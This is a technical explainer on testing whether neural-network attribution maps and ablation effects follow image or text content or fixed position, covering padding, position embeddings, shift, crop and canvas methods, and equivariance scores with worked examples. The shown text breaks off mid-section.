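# Shift, crop and padding controls: testing whether attributions and ablation effects follow content or position

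## What it means for an attribution to follow position instead of content

An attribution map gives each part of a neural network's input (a pixel, a time step, a token of text) a score meant to show how much that part mattered to the output. For images, researchers usually draw the map as a heatmap over the picture. In an ablation, the experimenter removes or replaces part of the input or the network and measures how the output changes. Both methods often identify a location as important. That location may matter because of its content or only because of its position, such as next to the border of an image or at the start of a text. A position-shift control distinguishes these explanations by moving the content relative to the input's boundaries and repeating the measurement.

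In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) encountered the problem with photographs of buildings. They trained a small linear classifier (a probe) on the internal activations of ResNet50, a standard convolutional image classifier, to recognise whether a photo contains a building. They then mapped which locations pushed the probe towards "building", and the maps often highlighted an upper corner of the photo.

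Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect that the corner lights up because of padding, the values that a convolutional network places around the edges of an image, which can make a corner's activations distinctive whatever the photo shows. Another possible explanation is sky, which suggests an outdoor photo, and outdoor photos tend to have buildings in them. But a sky detector should light up all of the sky, and this map lit up one spot. When the researchers retrained the probe on activations summed over all locations, so that it could no longer weight one corner specially, the corner lit up much less. That makes it fairly likely that location plays a part, but it doesn't show whether the corner also needs sky in it.

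### Invariance and equivariance

Write f for the model, x for the input and f(x) for the output, for example the score for "cat". Write e(x) for the attribution map and g for a shift, so that gx is the same input with its content moved by a fixed amount. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, work with two properties. A model is invariant when

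f(gx) = f(x),

so that moving the cat leaves the score for "cat" alone. A map is equivariant when

e(gx) = g e(x),

so that moving the cat moves the bright region by the same amount. One of their examples is a heart trace. If a model finds the same abnormal heartbeat after the trace slides along in time, the highlighted stretch should slide along with it.

A location-driven map instead has e(gx) ≈ e(x), so the bright region stays in place when the content moves. This invariance is desirable in a classifier's output but a warning sign in its map. For ablation, let D(S, x) be the drop in output caused by removing region S from x, and let gS be the region in its new place. The matching condition is that the effect follows content if D(gS, gx) = D(S, x).

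Some attribution methods are equivariant whenever the model is invariant. A shift g can be treated as a reordering of the image's pixel values, with pixels that leave on one side coming back on the other. Differentiating f(gx) = f(x) gives gᵀ∇f(gx) = ∇f(x). The transpose of a reordering is its inverse, so ∇f(gx) = g∇f(x), and the plain gradient map moves with the content. So does gradient × input, which multiplies the gradient by the pixel values. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a baseline image x₀ to x and multiplies the average by x − x₀. For its map to move with the content, the shift must also leave the baseline unchanged, as it does a uniform grey image. A patterned baseline would leave its pattern at a fixed place in every map.

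Real shifts do not wrap around, and real networks are only roughly invariant. Even if f gives the same score for an image and its shifted copy, the attribution map may not move with the content, because the network may compute that score differently for each. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) prove that the map from their own attribution method moves with the content if the activations at every layer also move with it and the final score stays the same. Swin, a common vision transformer, breaks this condition for most shifts because it processes patches in windows seven wide and later merges them in twos, and the two grids do not line up.

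### Two causes of a location-driven map

If the content moves and the attribution map stays where it was, the model may really be using position. Bruintjes and van Gemert (2025), in *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers*, give a clear case in SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos where the task is to read only the middle digit. Shifting the photo by one digit changes the right answer to the neighbouring digit, so the map should stay in the middle instead of following the old digit. When they removed the model's position signal, accuracy fell sharply on SVHN but rose on EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images in which anything can appear anywhere. The results for ordinary photographs were in between, presumably because photographers tend to centre their subject.

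The building probe seems to belong here too. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues construct the underlying map so that its values add up to the probe's score, which means that the corner activations did contribute to the score. This doesn't establish what information those activations carried.

The other possibility is that the attribution method adds a positional pattern. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested for this by training two language classifiers, BERT and ModernBERT, on data where position could not predict the label. The data were sequences of 20 tokens, such as random strings of full stops and commas, with random labels, and both classifiers performed at chance. They then recorded which position each of six attribution methods ranked highest. Since no position was informative, the top positions should have been spread evenly. On the stops and commas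 with ModernBERT, the plain gradient ranked the start of the text highest far too often. Its distance from an even spread was 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.16 for integrated gradients and 0.07 for LIME, a method that removes tokens and fits a simple model to the results.

A network trained on noise may still arbitrarily favour one end of the text, so the gradient method may not account for all of the 0.66. But the methods were applied to the same networks, and Kamp and colleagues conclude that at least some methods add bias independently of the model. That seems right, although a gradient measures sensitivity to tiny changes and LIME measures the effect of removing parts of the input, so the two can differ without either being wrong. Nishankar and colleagues saw a similar gap in images. With the same Swin network and the same image shifts, their maps, once aligned, kept a rank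 correlation of about 0.90 with the originals, while a gradient map kept only 0.41 to 0.61.

Ablation can introduce a pattern through the value used to fill the removed region. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, pasted small pictures at varying places on large blank canvases and trained unpadded networks to classify them. On the largest grid, the networks reached 78.8% accuracy with a black canvas and 24.9% with a white one. Black pixels had the value zero, so the black canvas acted as zero padding. Filling a region near the edge with zeros may likewise move the border inward as well as remove content.

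When an attribution map stays in place as the image content moves, the attribution method is at fault only if it added that pattern itself. If the model uses position, the map is accurate, and any problem lies with the model or its training data. Standard benchmarks are poor at detecting patterns that the method adds. The Pointing Game, for example, checks whether a map's brightest pixel falls on the object. Nishankar and colleagues note that on datasets of large, centred objects, a fixed blob computed without using the image scores close to the maximum.

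### How position reaches a network

A convolution applies the same small filter across the whole image, but it treats pixels near the edges differently because the filter extends past the image there, and most networks fill the missing values with zeros. Along one axis, a filter 2k + 1 pixels wide uses an interior pixel in 2k + 1 outputs, but the a-th pixel from the edge in only a + k, for a up to k. With a five-pixel filter, the outermost pixel is used three times instead of five. In *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) showed that a single 5×5 filter followed by a global maximum could tell, without error, whether an identical patch was at the top left or the bottom right. Such a filter can learn to place its response slightly to one side of the patch, so that at one border the response falls outside the image and is lost. Stacked layers carry the effect inward.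 ResNet-18 could still classify location 128 pixels from the border, and every pixel of a standard 224-pixel image is within 112 pixels of one. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) fed a traffic-light detector an image of nothing but zeros. A one-pixel frame appeared in the second layer's activations, thickened layer by layer, and by the eighth was spreading inward as lines. Padding may not be the only source of position information. When Islam and colleagues removed it from a trained VGG16 network, the correlation between true horizontal position and the position they could read out of the activations fell from 0.74 to 0.38.

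Vision transformers get position information more explicitly. They cut the image into square patches, turn each patch into a vector and, in the basic design, add a learned vector for its place, called the position embedding: Yᵢ = Linear(Xᵢ) + Pᵢ. Pᵢ is the same for every image. *What DINO saw* (Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues, 2026) examined how much position information survives to the output of DINOv2, a widely used model trained without labels. On microscope images with no natural up or down, a linear probe could predict a patch's place from its output features with an R² of 0.8 or more, where 1 is perfect. Some individual channels rose almost steadily from one side of the image to the other, whatever the image showed. DINOv3 encodes only relative position and also had such channels, while several supervised models had far less positional bias. *Playing the network backward* (2026)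 points out that cutting an image into 16×16 patches breaks equivariance even without position embeddings, since a shift of a few pixels changes what every patch contains. *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* (2025) reports that position embeddings alone cannot fully account for the artefacts in vision transformers' features.

In language models position comes from the encoding and also from the causal mask, the rule that each token may draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Attention, the operation by which tokens draw on one another, has no order of its own. Without a mask or an encoding, reordering the tokens merely reorders the outputs. Most current models add rotary encoding (RoPE), which, as *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (2026) explains, rotates the vectors that attention compares so that the comparison depends on the distance between two tokens. On paper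 this hides absolute position. In practice it leaks, and Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, traced the leak to two sources. If r(i − j) is the raw attention score between tokens i and j, counting from zero, the final weight is

a(i, j) = exp(r(i − j)) / Z(i), with Z(i) = exp(r(0)) + … + exp(r(i)).

The numerator depends only on distance, but Z(i) has i + 1 terms and so depends on the position of token i. The other source is the first token, which can attend only to itself. Its activations therefore depend on nothing else in the text, and later tokens use them as a fixed reference point. In the three open models that Ruscio and colleagues studied, the mask accounted for between 49% and 80% of the leak at the first five positions. The total leak shrank about fourfold over the next few tokens and was small after the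 first 25, which suggests that a feature's exact position matters most near the start of a prompt. The mask can also create some position dependence without any positional encoding. In experiments in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), models with only a mask learned a bias towards the beginning of a sequence but could not learn one towards the end.

### Move the content, hold the rest

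The control follows from the definitions. It compares the output and the map, or the ablation effect, before and after moving the content, with as little else changed as possible. The comparison shows what moved, and can be made by eye or with a score for how well e(gx) matches g e(x). The output is as necessary as the map because it gives the first evidence of whether the move affects the model itself.

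Alsallakh and colleagues did this only for a model's output. Their detector gave a clearly visible traffic light a score of 7%. When they shifted the whole scene up or down, the same light got a high score as long as it lay outside one horizontal band. The light itself had not changed, so the low score came from its position.

The building photo needs a more carefully chosen shift. If sky fills the top of the picture, sliding it sideways leaves sky in the corner, so the test can't separate content from position. The shift has to bring something else into the corner, such as a rooftop. The bright spot was following content if it moves with the original patch of sky, and position if it stays in the corner, on the rooftop. If it disappears, that would suggest that the probe depends on sky being in the corner.

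### The constant-shift test moves nothing

One well-known test sounds like this control and is something else. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, proposed a requirement that they call "input invariance". They add a constant m to the pixel values of every image and adjust the first layer's biases to cancel it:

wᵀ(x + m) + (b − wᵀm) = wᵀx + b.

The original and adjusted networks then have the same activations, outputs and gradients, so an attribution method should return the same map for both. On handwritten digits, with pixel values shifted from [0, 1] to [−1, 0], plain gradients passed this test and gradient × input failed. Integrated gradients passed with a baseline set to the darkest pixel value in the data and failed with a baseline of zeros. When the added constant was an image of a checkered box, integrated gradients failed with every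 baseline tested, and the box appeared in the map.

The constant-shift test is a useful check on how a method handles baselines and units, but it shifts brightness and leaves every pen stroke in place, so passing it is no evidence about location. A fixed blob in the middle of the image, drawn without using the input, would pass. Plain gradients did pass, although the positions they favoured were further from an even spread than any other method's in five of the six combinations of dataset and model that Kamp and colleagues tried. Failing the test is no evidence about location either, since gradient × input fails it, yet on an exactly shift-invariant model its map moves with the content.

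## How to move content within an image without changing anything else

Content can't strictly be moved within an image without changing anything else. The frame is fixed, so something has to fill the space the content leaves, and part of the content may fall outside the frame. Researchers can handle this in four ways: wrapping the image round, putting it on a larger canvas, sliding a crop window over a larger scene, or cutting out one object and pasting it elsewhere. They can also leave the content in place and change the padding at the border. Each of these methods changes something besides position, and the effect of that change is easy to mistake for an effect of position.

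### Cyclic shift

A cyclic shift moves every pixel the same distance and puts those that fall off one edge back on the opposite edge. It loses no pixels, takes one line of code, and is exactly the shift used in the equations for invariance and equivariance. But it creates a seam where the old left and right edges meet, and it puts content in odd places. For example, a vertical shift can put a strip of ground above the sky, and a large object can be split between opposite sides of the image.

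*Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets* (Szabó and Horváth, 2023) used cyclic shifts, chosen by hand, to move the objects in 100 photos to the border. The photos came from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. VGG-16, a convolutional classifier, got 7% of the shifted photos right, compared with 70.8% of ordinary ImageNet test photos. ResNet-50 got 5% of the shifted photos and 72.1% of the ordinary ones right. One photo of a junco, a small songbird, was classified correctly with 74% confidence before the shift and as an ostrich with 99% confidence after it. The confidence of Mask R-CNN, a network that finds and outlines objects, also fell for smaller objects as they neared the border. In one example, it fell even though the whole object was still in the frame.

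The seam might explain some of this. Szabó and Horváth argue that it doesn't, because smaller shifts also create a seam and barely changed the classification. Their argument is reasonable, but a small shift leaves the seam near the edge, while a larger one moves it towards the middle. They also retrained the classifiers with circular padding, which fills each layer's border with values from the opposite edge. These networks classified 65% to 68% of the same 100 photos correctly. But circular padding always joins opposite edges, so these networks had processed seams throughout training.

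Another of their experiments is better evidence because it has no seam. They pasted handwritten digits onto large photographs and chose crop windows that put the digit near either the middle or the edge. They then trained U-nets, a common type of network for labelling each pixel, to find and classify the digits. When the training digits were all near the middle, the average loss was more than 16,000 times higher on digits near the edge than on those near the middle. When the training digits were all near the edge, the loss was only about 1.9 times higher in the middle. So networks can fail at the border even without a seam, and the size of the failure depends on where objects appeared in training. The seam may still have contributed to the fall to 7%.

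Cyclic shifts are also a poor test of networks built to withstand them. In *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025), a small vision transformer kept its prediction under 83.7% of random whole-pixel cyclic shifts. A version with adaptive sampling, which makes the network exactly invariant to these shifts, kept it under 100% of them but only 87.5% of half-pixel shifts. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) tested a convolutional network designed for cyclic invariance on ordinary one-pixel shifts, in which one column of pixels leaves the image and a new one enters. For about a tenth of the images, at least one such shift changed which other photo had the closest representation in the network.

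A cyclic shift works best when the seam is barely visible. This is true for images of handwritten digits on a plain background, because their opposite edges match, and roughly true for uniform textures such as many micrographs.

### A larger canvas

Instead of wrapping the image, a researcher can place all of it on a larger plain canvas, first in one position and then in another. This preserves all the content, so every pixel of it can be compared. However, the canvas adds a coloured surround and a sharp edge around the image. The image usually has to be shrunk too, because most classifiers expect a fixed input size. For example, shrinking a 224-pixel photo to 160 pixels leaves 64 pixels of room on a 224-pixel canvas. The shrunken photo may get a different score for reasons unrelated to position, so the fair comparison is between two placements on the canvas, not between a placement and the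 full-size original.

The background colour can determine the result. Lin, Lee and colleagues (2022) found this in *Unveiling The Mask of Position-Information Pattern Through the Mist of Image Features* when they repeated an experiment by Kayhan and van Gemert, in which a network must tell whether a red square is to the left or the right of a green one. In the training images, both squares are in the top half for one answer and in the bottom half for the other. Half of the test images reverse this pairing, so a network that relies on height gets them wrong. Kayhan and van Gemert used a black background to test F-Conv, a padding scheme wide enough that the filter uses border pixels as often as interior ones. With zero padding, F-Conv got 89.24% of the reversed images right on a black background but 4.77% on a grey one.

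Zero padding continues a black background perfectly, so the network has no border to detect. On grey, the padding forms a black frame, and the distance to the frame reveals the height of the squares. F-Conv with replicate padding, which repeats the image's own edge pixels, scored 93.65% on black and 94.99% on grey. A result from a single background colour may not hold for others, as Islam and colleagues' black and white canvases also showed.

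The natural fill colour is the one that becomes zero after preprocessing. For many networks that is mid-grey, not black, because preprocessing subtracts the average colour of the training images. But this masks the border only at the first layer, as Alsallakh and colleagues found with their all-zero image. It's safer to run the whole test with two colours and trust the results if they agree.

The canvas works well when no larger scene exists, as with most datasets of small fixed-size images, and when the image already has a plain background that the canvas can extend.

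### A crop window over a larger scene

For photographs, the best default is to move the crop window and keep the scene still. Shifman and Weiss compare this to turning a camera slightly, so that part of the scene leaves the view on one side and a new part enters on the other. The extra pixels this requires are often already available, because the usual ImageNet preprocessing resizes a photo to 256×256 pixels and crops a 224×224 window from it, leaving 32 spare pixels in both height and width.

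The 256-pixel image has columns 0 to 255. Window A, at offset 0, covers columns 0 to 223, and window B, at offset 32, covers columns 32 to 255. They share the 192 columns from 32 to 223. Content at column c of window A appears at column c − 32 of window B, so the test compares columns 32 to 223 of A's attribution map with columns 0 to 191 of B's. The remaining 32 columns of each window have no counterpart in the other, so including them would change content as well as position. If the window also moves down by 32 pixels, the shared area is 192×192, or 73% of the window.

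Two strips of the shared columns are especially useful. Scene columns 32 to 63 lie against the left border in B but well inside the frame in A, and columns 192 to 223 lie against the right border in A but inside the frame in B. Suppose A's map has a bright spot at column 210. If the spot follows content, it will be at column 178 in B. If it follows position, it will stay at column 210, which in B is outside the shared area. A score computed on the shared columns would then show that the spot had disappeared, but not where it went, so it's worth looking at the full maps as well.

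The weakness of this method is that other content enters and leaves the frame. The score for "duck" may fall, for example, because a lake is no longer in view. Shifman and Weiss used only images in which the object stayed fully visible in every crop. Even so, the probability that DINOv2, the label-free vision transformer from the previous section, gave to "golf ball" changed drastically across 32 such crops of a single photo. Over 1,000 photos, DINOv2 with a simple classifier on top kept its label under 97.6% of random one-pixel shifts. Yet for about 38% of the photos, at least one shift of one pixel changed which of 1,300 other photos from the same class was the nearest match. An unchanged label is therefore weak evidence that the network processed the two crops in the same way, and an attribution map depends on that processing.

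*An Empirical Method to Quantify the Peripheral Performance Degradation in Deep Networks* (Wloka and Tsotsos, 2020) is the most careful border study of this kind. Wloka and Tsotsos pasted an object in a fixed place in a large photograph and moved an 800-pixel crop window so that the object lay at different distances from the border. An earlier experiment that Tsotsos also worked on moved the object within the scene, which also changes what it is next to. The 2020 study used 284 objects and 34 backgrounds, which gave 3,980 object-background pairs, each at four object sizes. The backgrounds were at least 1,600 pixels in both directions so that the window could put the object in a corner. The model tested was a standard pretrained Mask R-CNN.

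For objects 40 pixels long, the share with any overlapping detection was about 10 to 15 percentage points lower near the border, and the deficit was measurable up to 75 pixels into the image. A band that wide covers about a third of an 800-pixel image. For 64-pixel objects, the loss along the extreme edge was 7 to 10 points. For 96-pixel objects, it was 2 to 3 points along the edge and about 6 in the corners, and for 144-pixel objects it was under 2 points even in the corners. These losses are much smaller than the collapse that Szabó and Horváth found with cyclic shifts. The networks and tasks differ, so the seam may not be the cause, but the gap in results is a good reason to try a second method before reporting a number.

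Most of a large object's pixels remain far from the border even when the object is pushed against it, so a null result from a control with a large object doesn't rule out a border effect on a small one.

### Cutting out an object and pasting it elsewhere

The methods above move everything together. Cutting and pasting moves one object while its background stays in place, so it can separate the effect of the object from that of the background behind it. If an attribution map highlights a dog on a sofa, the model may be relying on the sofa, and shifting the whole image won't reveal that.

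This precision has side effects. The object may look less plausible against its new background, its outline may have a sharp edge or a fringe of the old background, and the place it came from needs filling in. Wloka and Tsotsos took several precautions. They marked the regions of each background where each type of object could plausibly appear, such as the sky for aeroplanes. They discarded objects with missing parts, and they dropped the entire bicycle class because the old background showed through the spokes. They also avoided placing objects where something in the background should have hidden part of them.

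An easy way to control for paste edges is to cut out the object in the baseline image too and paste it into a slightly different spot, so that both images contain a pasted object and a filled hole. A video game avoids the problem because the program can redraw an object anywhere without cut edges.

Pasting can also show how a network's response varies with location. Alsallakh and colleagues gave their detector baseline images with a single traffic light, each at a different location, and plotted the score by location. The detector missed the light exactly in the horizontal band where they had found artefacts in its activations. This agreement is stronger evidence for a blind spot than results from shifting one road scene up and down.

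### Changing the padding while the content stays put

Another method is to leave the content in place and change the padding around the image, then check whether the output and the attribution map change. This avoids seams, lost content and paste edges, but it tests only one source of position information. It doesn't work on a standard vision transformer, whose patches fit the image exactly and leave no padding to change.

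Alsallakh and colleagues switched their detector from zero padding to mirror padding, which fills the border with a reflection of the values just inside it. The blind band disappeared, and scores became nearly even across the image. Retraining with mirror padding also raised the detector's average precision from 49.58% to 57% at the usual threshold for overlap with the true box.

Zero padding can also be lopsided. A row of 224 values with one zero added at each end has 226 positions, numbered 0 to 225. A filter three wide that moves in steps of two starts at positions 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 222, where it covers positions 222 to 224. It uses the zero on the left but never reaches the one on the right. With 225 values there are 227 positions, the last step covers 224 to 226, and the filter uses both zeros. ResNets take a step of two five times, so the padding is even only when the input size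 is one more than a multiple of 32, which the standard size of 224 is not. Retraining ResNet-50 at 225 pixels made its filters much more symmetrical and raised its accuracy from 75.65% to 76.01%.

Opposite borders of a convolutional network, whether left and right or top and bottom, may not be equivalent, so a position-shift control should move content in both directions along each axis. The asymmetry doesn't always affect performance, though. Wloka and Tsotsos found no significant difference between opposite borders in Mask R-CNN.

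Switching the padding of a trained network exposes it to border values unlike those it learned from. Retraining avoids this but produces a different network, whose attribution maps may differ for other reasons. Lin and colleagues avoided both problems by cutting the input from a much larger satellite image and comparing the features computed with ordinary padding to those computed with the actual neighbouring pixels. The network and the content are the same in both runs, so any difference comes from the padding. Layers with a stride of two can shift the feature grid slightly between the runs, and the researcher has to correct for this before comparing.

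In ResNet-50 with zero padding, this difference was 0.09 times the ordinary variation in the features before training and 0.82 times after it. Four other types of padding gave values between 0.66 and 0.75 after training, so changing the type and retraining would not have removed the effect. The measure averages absolute differences, so it includes any error in approximating the surroundings as well as any fixed positional pattern. Still, the difference tended to be largest in the corners in the trained networks. That fits the building probe from the previous section, which also ran on ResNet-50 and activated in an upper corner.

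### Shift sizes, patches and strides

The distance moved matters as much as the method. Michaeli and Soudry point out that cutting an image into 16-pixel patches is the same operation as a convolution with a filter 16 pixels wide that moves 16 pixels at a time. If the content moves right by 16 pixels, each patch's old content moves intact to the next patch on the right. If it moves by 8 pixels, the patch at columns 16 to 31 receives the content from columns 8 to 23, half from its left neighbour and half from itself. Every patch then has contents that no patch had in the original image. A relative position encoding doesn't help, because it doesn't change what is in the patches.

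The right shift therefore depends on the model's patch size. In the worked crop example, 32 pixels is exactly two 16-pixel patches, so patch columns 2 to 13 of window A match patch columns 0 to 11 of window B. DINOv2 has 14-pixel patches, so a 32-pixel shift would leave the two patch grids misaligned. A shift of 28 pixels is exactly two patches and leaves 196 shared pixel columns.

Strides cause the same problem in convolutional networks. A layer with a stride of two keeps every second value. If its input moves by one pixel, the layer keeps the values it dropped before. If the input moves by two pixels, it keeps the same values, one place further along. VGG-16 and the ResNets halve the resolution five times, so away from the borders, only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels move all of their activations without changing them. For a 224-pixel image, their last feature map has 7×7 cells, one for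 every 32×32 pixels. If the content moves by 16 pixels, an attribution map built from those cells can't move with it and can only redistribute brightness between neighbouring cells. Swin's attention windows add another grid, and most shifts don't line up with it.

An aligned shift tests position more cleanly because it keeps the contents of each patch intact. An unaligned shift tests position and sensitivity to the patch grid together. Both are legitimate, but if a map follows a 16-pixel shift and not an 8-pixel one, the grid caused the failure and the map isn't tied to a position in the frame.

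### Using many crops to separate position from content

Two crops of an image can show that part of a result stays at the same position when the content moves, and hundreds of crops make it possible to estimate that part. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2024) did this in *Denoising Vision Transformers* for the features of vision transformers, which often contain grid-like artefacts at similar positions whatever the image shows.

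They take 768 random crops of one photo, resize them all to the input size, flip about half of them, and record the transformer's output for every patch. Consider a dog's ear in the photo. In one crop it falls in the top left patch, in another near the middle. Let yₖ(i) be the output for patch i of crop k, and let sₖ(i) be the place in the photo that this patch shows. The method fits

yₖ(i) ≈ F(sₖ(i)) + G(i) + residual.

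F depends only on the place in the photo, so it captures effects that follow the content. G depends only on the place in the input frame and is the same for all 768 crops, so it captures effects that stay at the same place in the frame. The residual captures effects that depend on both, such as an artefact that appears only on plain backgrounds. A single crop could not separate F from G, because each place in the photo would appear at only one place in the frame. The fitting first learns F and G without the residual. It then freezes G and adds the residual, with a penalty to keep the residual small, because otherwise the residual could absorb everything.

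Yang and colleagues checked the separation by scoring, from 0 to 1, how strongly features depend on their coordinates. For DINOv2, the original features scored 0.44, the fixed part G 0.54 and the content part F 0.22. For DeiT-III, a transformer trained on class labels, the three scores were 0.34, 0.32 and 0.06. One wouldn't expect F to score zero, because content in real photographs is related to position, as with the sky, which is usually at the top.

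Fitting one photo takes well over a minute, so Yang and colleagues also trained a small network to predict F directly from the ordinary output. With DINOv2 features, this network raised the accuracy of a standard method for finding the main object in a photo without labels from 30.8% to 58.0% on one benchmark. But object detectors trained on the cleaned features did no better at first, and they had to add plain position signals back. *ElasticDino* (2026) similarly warns that removing all positional information severely weakens a model's ability to relate objects spatially.

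The fast version also leaves much of the positional information in the features. When Pawlowsky and colleagues predicted patch coordinates from DINOv2's features on micrographs, R² was 0.86 before the cleaning and 0.80 after it. The left-to-right bias shrank, but the up-and-down bias became more prominent, possibly because the small network learned from everyday photographs, in which vertical position is informative.

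The method separates features, but the same fit should work on attribution maps. G would be the part of the map that depends on location, and F the part that follows content. The fit would need many crops, since Yang and colleagues found that it overfits with few.

### Older networks and newer ones

The border measurements above date from 2020 to 2023 and come from convolutional networks such as VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Mask R-CNN. The same methods work on newer models, but the measured values don't apply to them. Newer vision transformers still have the problem, though the evidence comes mostly from their internal features.

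Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues (2026) found in *INSID3* that positional information in DINOv3's features interfered with matching objects between photos. Features from the left side of one photo tended to match the left side of an unrelated photo, especially where the second had only plain background. The researchers fed the model an image of random noise, found the main directions in which its features varied, and removed those directions from the features of real photos. This improved accuracy by up to 6.6 percentage points on the related task of finding corresponding points in two images. Pawlowsky and colleagues also found more positional information in DINOv3 than in DINOv2. On micrographs, they could predict patch coordinates from DINOv3's features with an R² of 0.97, compared with 0.12 for CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. *AutoRASOR* (2026), which describes an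 automated electron microscope, reports that DINOv3's positional bias, averaged over 45 micrographs, is stronger in later layers.

*Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (Lin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the features such patterns account for. White noise has no spatial structure, so any smooth pattern in the response to it comes from the model. In the mid-sized DINOv3, 2% of the feature directions carry this pattern, and they account for 65% of the variation in features of ordinary photos. In DINOv2, the figures are 8% and 53%. The original DINO has only a faint pattern, although Pawlowsky and colleagues could still read position from it with an R² of about 0.7. The two findings are compatible because a probe can detect a signal that accounts for little of the total variation.

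Cuttano and colleagues suspect that the pattern comes from a training step specific to DINOv3, which keeps the relations between patches stable. Lin, Qin and colleagues have better evidence on the cause. They trained transformers from scratch with the same data and architecture, and the pattern stayed strong up to the last layer only when the model was also trained to predict the features of hidden patches.

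A noise image is a quick first check, since it has no content for a map to follow. It can't replace tests that move real content, because the positional pattern may be weaker in images that have content. For the mid-sized DINOv2, the R² for position was 0.89 on noise, 0.76 on micrographs and 0.57 on photos of everyday textures.

### A procedure in order

1. Look up the model's patch size or total stride and choose a shift that is a multiple of it: 32 pixels for 16-pixel patches and for ResNets, 28 for 14-pixel patches.
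2. Find scenes larger than the input and cut two windows that both contain the whole object and the surroundings likely to matter. If there is no larger scene, place the image on a canvas, in two colours.
3. Run the model on both versions and compare the outputs before looking at any map.
4. Compute both maps with the same settings, match up the shared rows and columns, and look at the full maps as well.
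5. Repeat with moves to the left, right, top and bottom, on many images and with small objects among them.
6. Repeat with a second method that has different side effects, such as a canvas after a crop.
7. If a convolutional network's map stays at a border, replace the padding with real surrounding pixels and see whether the bright region goes away.
8. Try a shift of half a patch or half a stride last, to learn how much the result depends on alignment.

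## Scoring whether the map moved with the content

Shifting an image gives the researcher two attribution maps to compare. For a single image, it's often enough to look at them side by side. For hundreds of images, a score is more practical, and it also includes faint parts of the map that viewers miss. One score isn't enough, though, because a map can match its shifted original without following the content.

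### The moved score and the stayed score

Crabbé and van der Schaar define an equivariance score. It compares the map of the shifted input, e(gx), with the original map shifted by the same amount, g e(x), and averages the result over a set G of shifts:

Equiv(e, x) = (1/|G|) Σ s[e(gx), g e(x)].

Here s is the cosine similarity of two maps:

s(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√(Σ aᵢ²) · √(Σ bᵢ²)).

Cosine similarity equals 1 when one map is a positive multiple of the other. If neither map has negative values, it equals 0 only when no cell is above zero in both. With negative values, it can fall to −1. If the whole map gets brighter by the same factor after the shift, the score doesn't change.

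They also define an invariance score, which leaves the original map where it was:

Inv(e, x) = (1/|G|) Σ s[e(gx), e(x)].

The invariance score is meant for explanations that shouldn't change when the content moves, such as a ranking of the training examples that influenced a prediction. For an attribution map, it measures how much of the map stayed at the same place in the frame. Easier names are "stayed score" for the invariance score and "moved score" for the equivariance score.

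Take an input of eight cells in a row, with this map:

(3, 0, 1, 4, 1, 0, 0, 3).

The 1, 4, 1 follows the content, and the 3s at the ends are a border artefact. Now shift the input cyclically by two cells to the right. The 1, 4, 1 moves and the 3s don't:

(3, 0, 0, 0, 1, 4, 1, 3).

The moved score compares the new map with the original map shifted by the same two cells, which is (0, 3, 3, 0, 1, 4, 1, 0). Multiplying the two maps cell by cell and summing gives 1 + 16 + 1 = 18. The squared values in each map sum to 36, so the divisor is √36 × √36 = 36 and the moved score is 18/36 = 0.50. The stayed score uses the unshifted original map. The two end cells contribute 9 each, and the fifth cell, where the content's old and new positions overlap, contributes 1, so the stayed score is 19/36 = 0.53. The two scores are nearly equal because part of the map followed the content and part stayed at the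 border.

The same shift gives these scores for simpler maps:

| Original map | Moved | Stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Content only: (0, 0, 1, 4, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Border only: (3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 3) | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Both: (3, 0, 1, 4, 1, 0, 0, 3) | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Flat: (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Reporting both scores matters because a flat map gets a perfect moved score even though it contains no information about the content, and a very smooth map gets a nearly perfect one.

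However, a map with two scores near 0.50 may be scattered at random rather than mixed. The eight values in the example average 1.5. If a method scattered them at random every time, the products would add up to 8 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 18 on average, and both scores would again be about 0.50, which is therefore the chance level for this map. Subtracting each map's mean before taking the cosine turns it into a correlation, for which the chance level is zero. The moved score is then 0.00 and the stayed score is 0.06. This scale is better for comparing methods, but it still can't distinguish a mixed map from a scattered one.

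The scores also depend on the size of the shift. With a shift of one cell, the mixed map scores 0.75 and 0.72, because the content still overlaps its old position and the border artefact overlaps its own shifted copy. With a shift of four cells, the content lands on the border artefact and both scores are 0.68. A useful shift is wider than the bright region and moves the content to where the map was dark. Averaging over all eight shifts, as the formula does, gives 0.68 for both scores, partly because the shift by zero always contributes a 1. It's better to leave out the zero shift and report the scores separately for each distance.

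With two crops of a larger scene, the moved score covers only the shared part, but the stayed score can use the whole frame.

### Averaging over many shifts

Averaging maps over many shifts can show what the two scores leave open. Suppose the researcher computes the map for all eight shifts of the example and averages the maps in place, without moving them back. Each cell receives the 1, the 4 and the other 1 once, which adds (1 + 4 + 1)/8 = 0.75 to the average. The two end cells also receive a 3 every time. The result is

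(3.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 3.75).

The content has become an even background, and the artefact is five times as high as everything around it.

Now suppose the researcher first shifts each map back by the amount its input moved. The content lines up again, and the 3s land on different cells each time, which adds 6/8 = 0.75 everywhere:

(0.75, 0.75, 1.75, 4.75, 1.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75).

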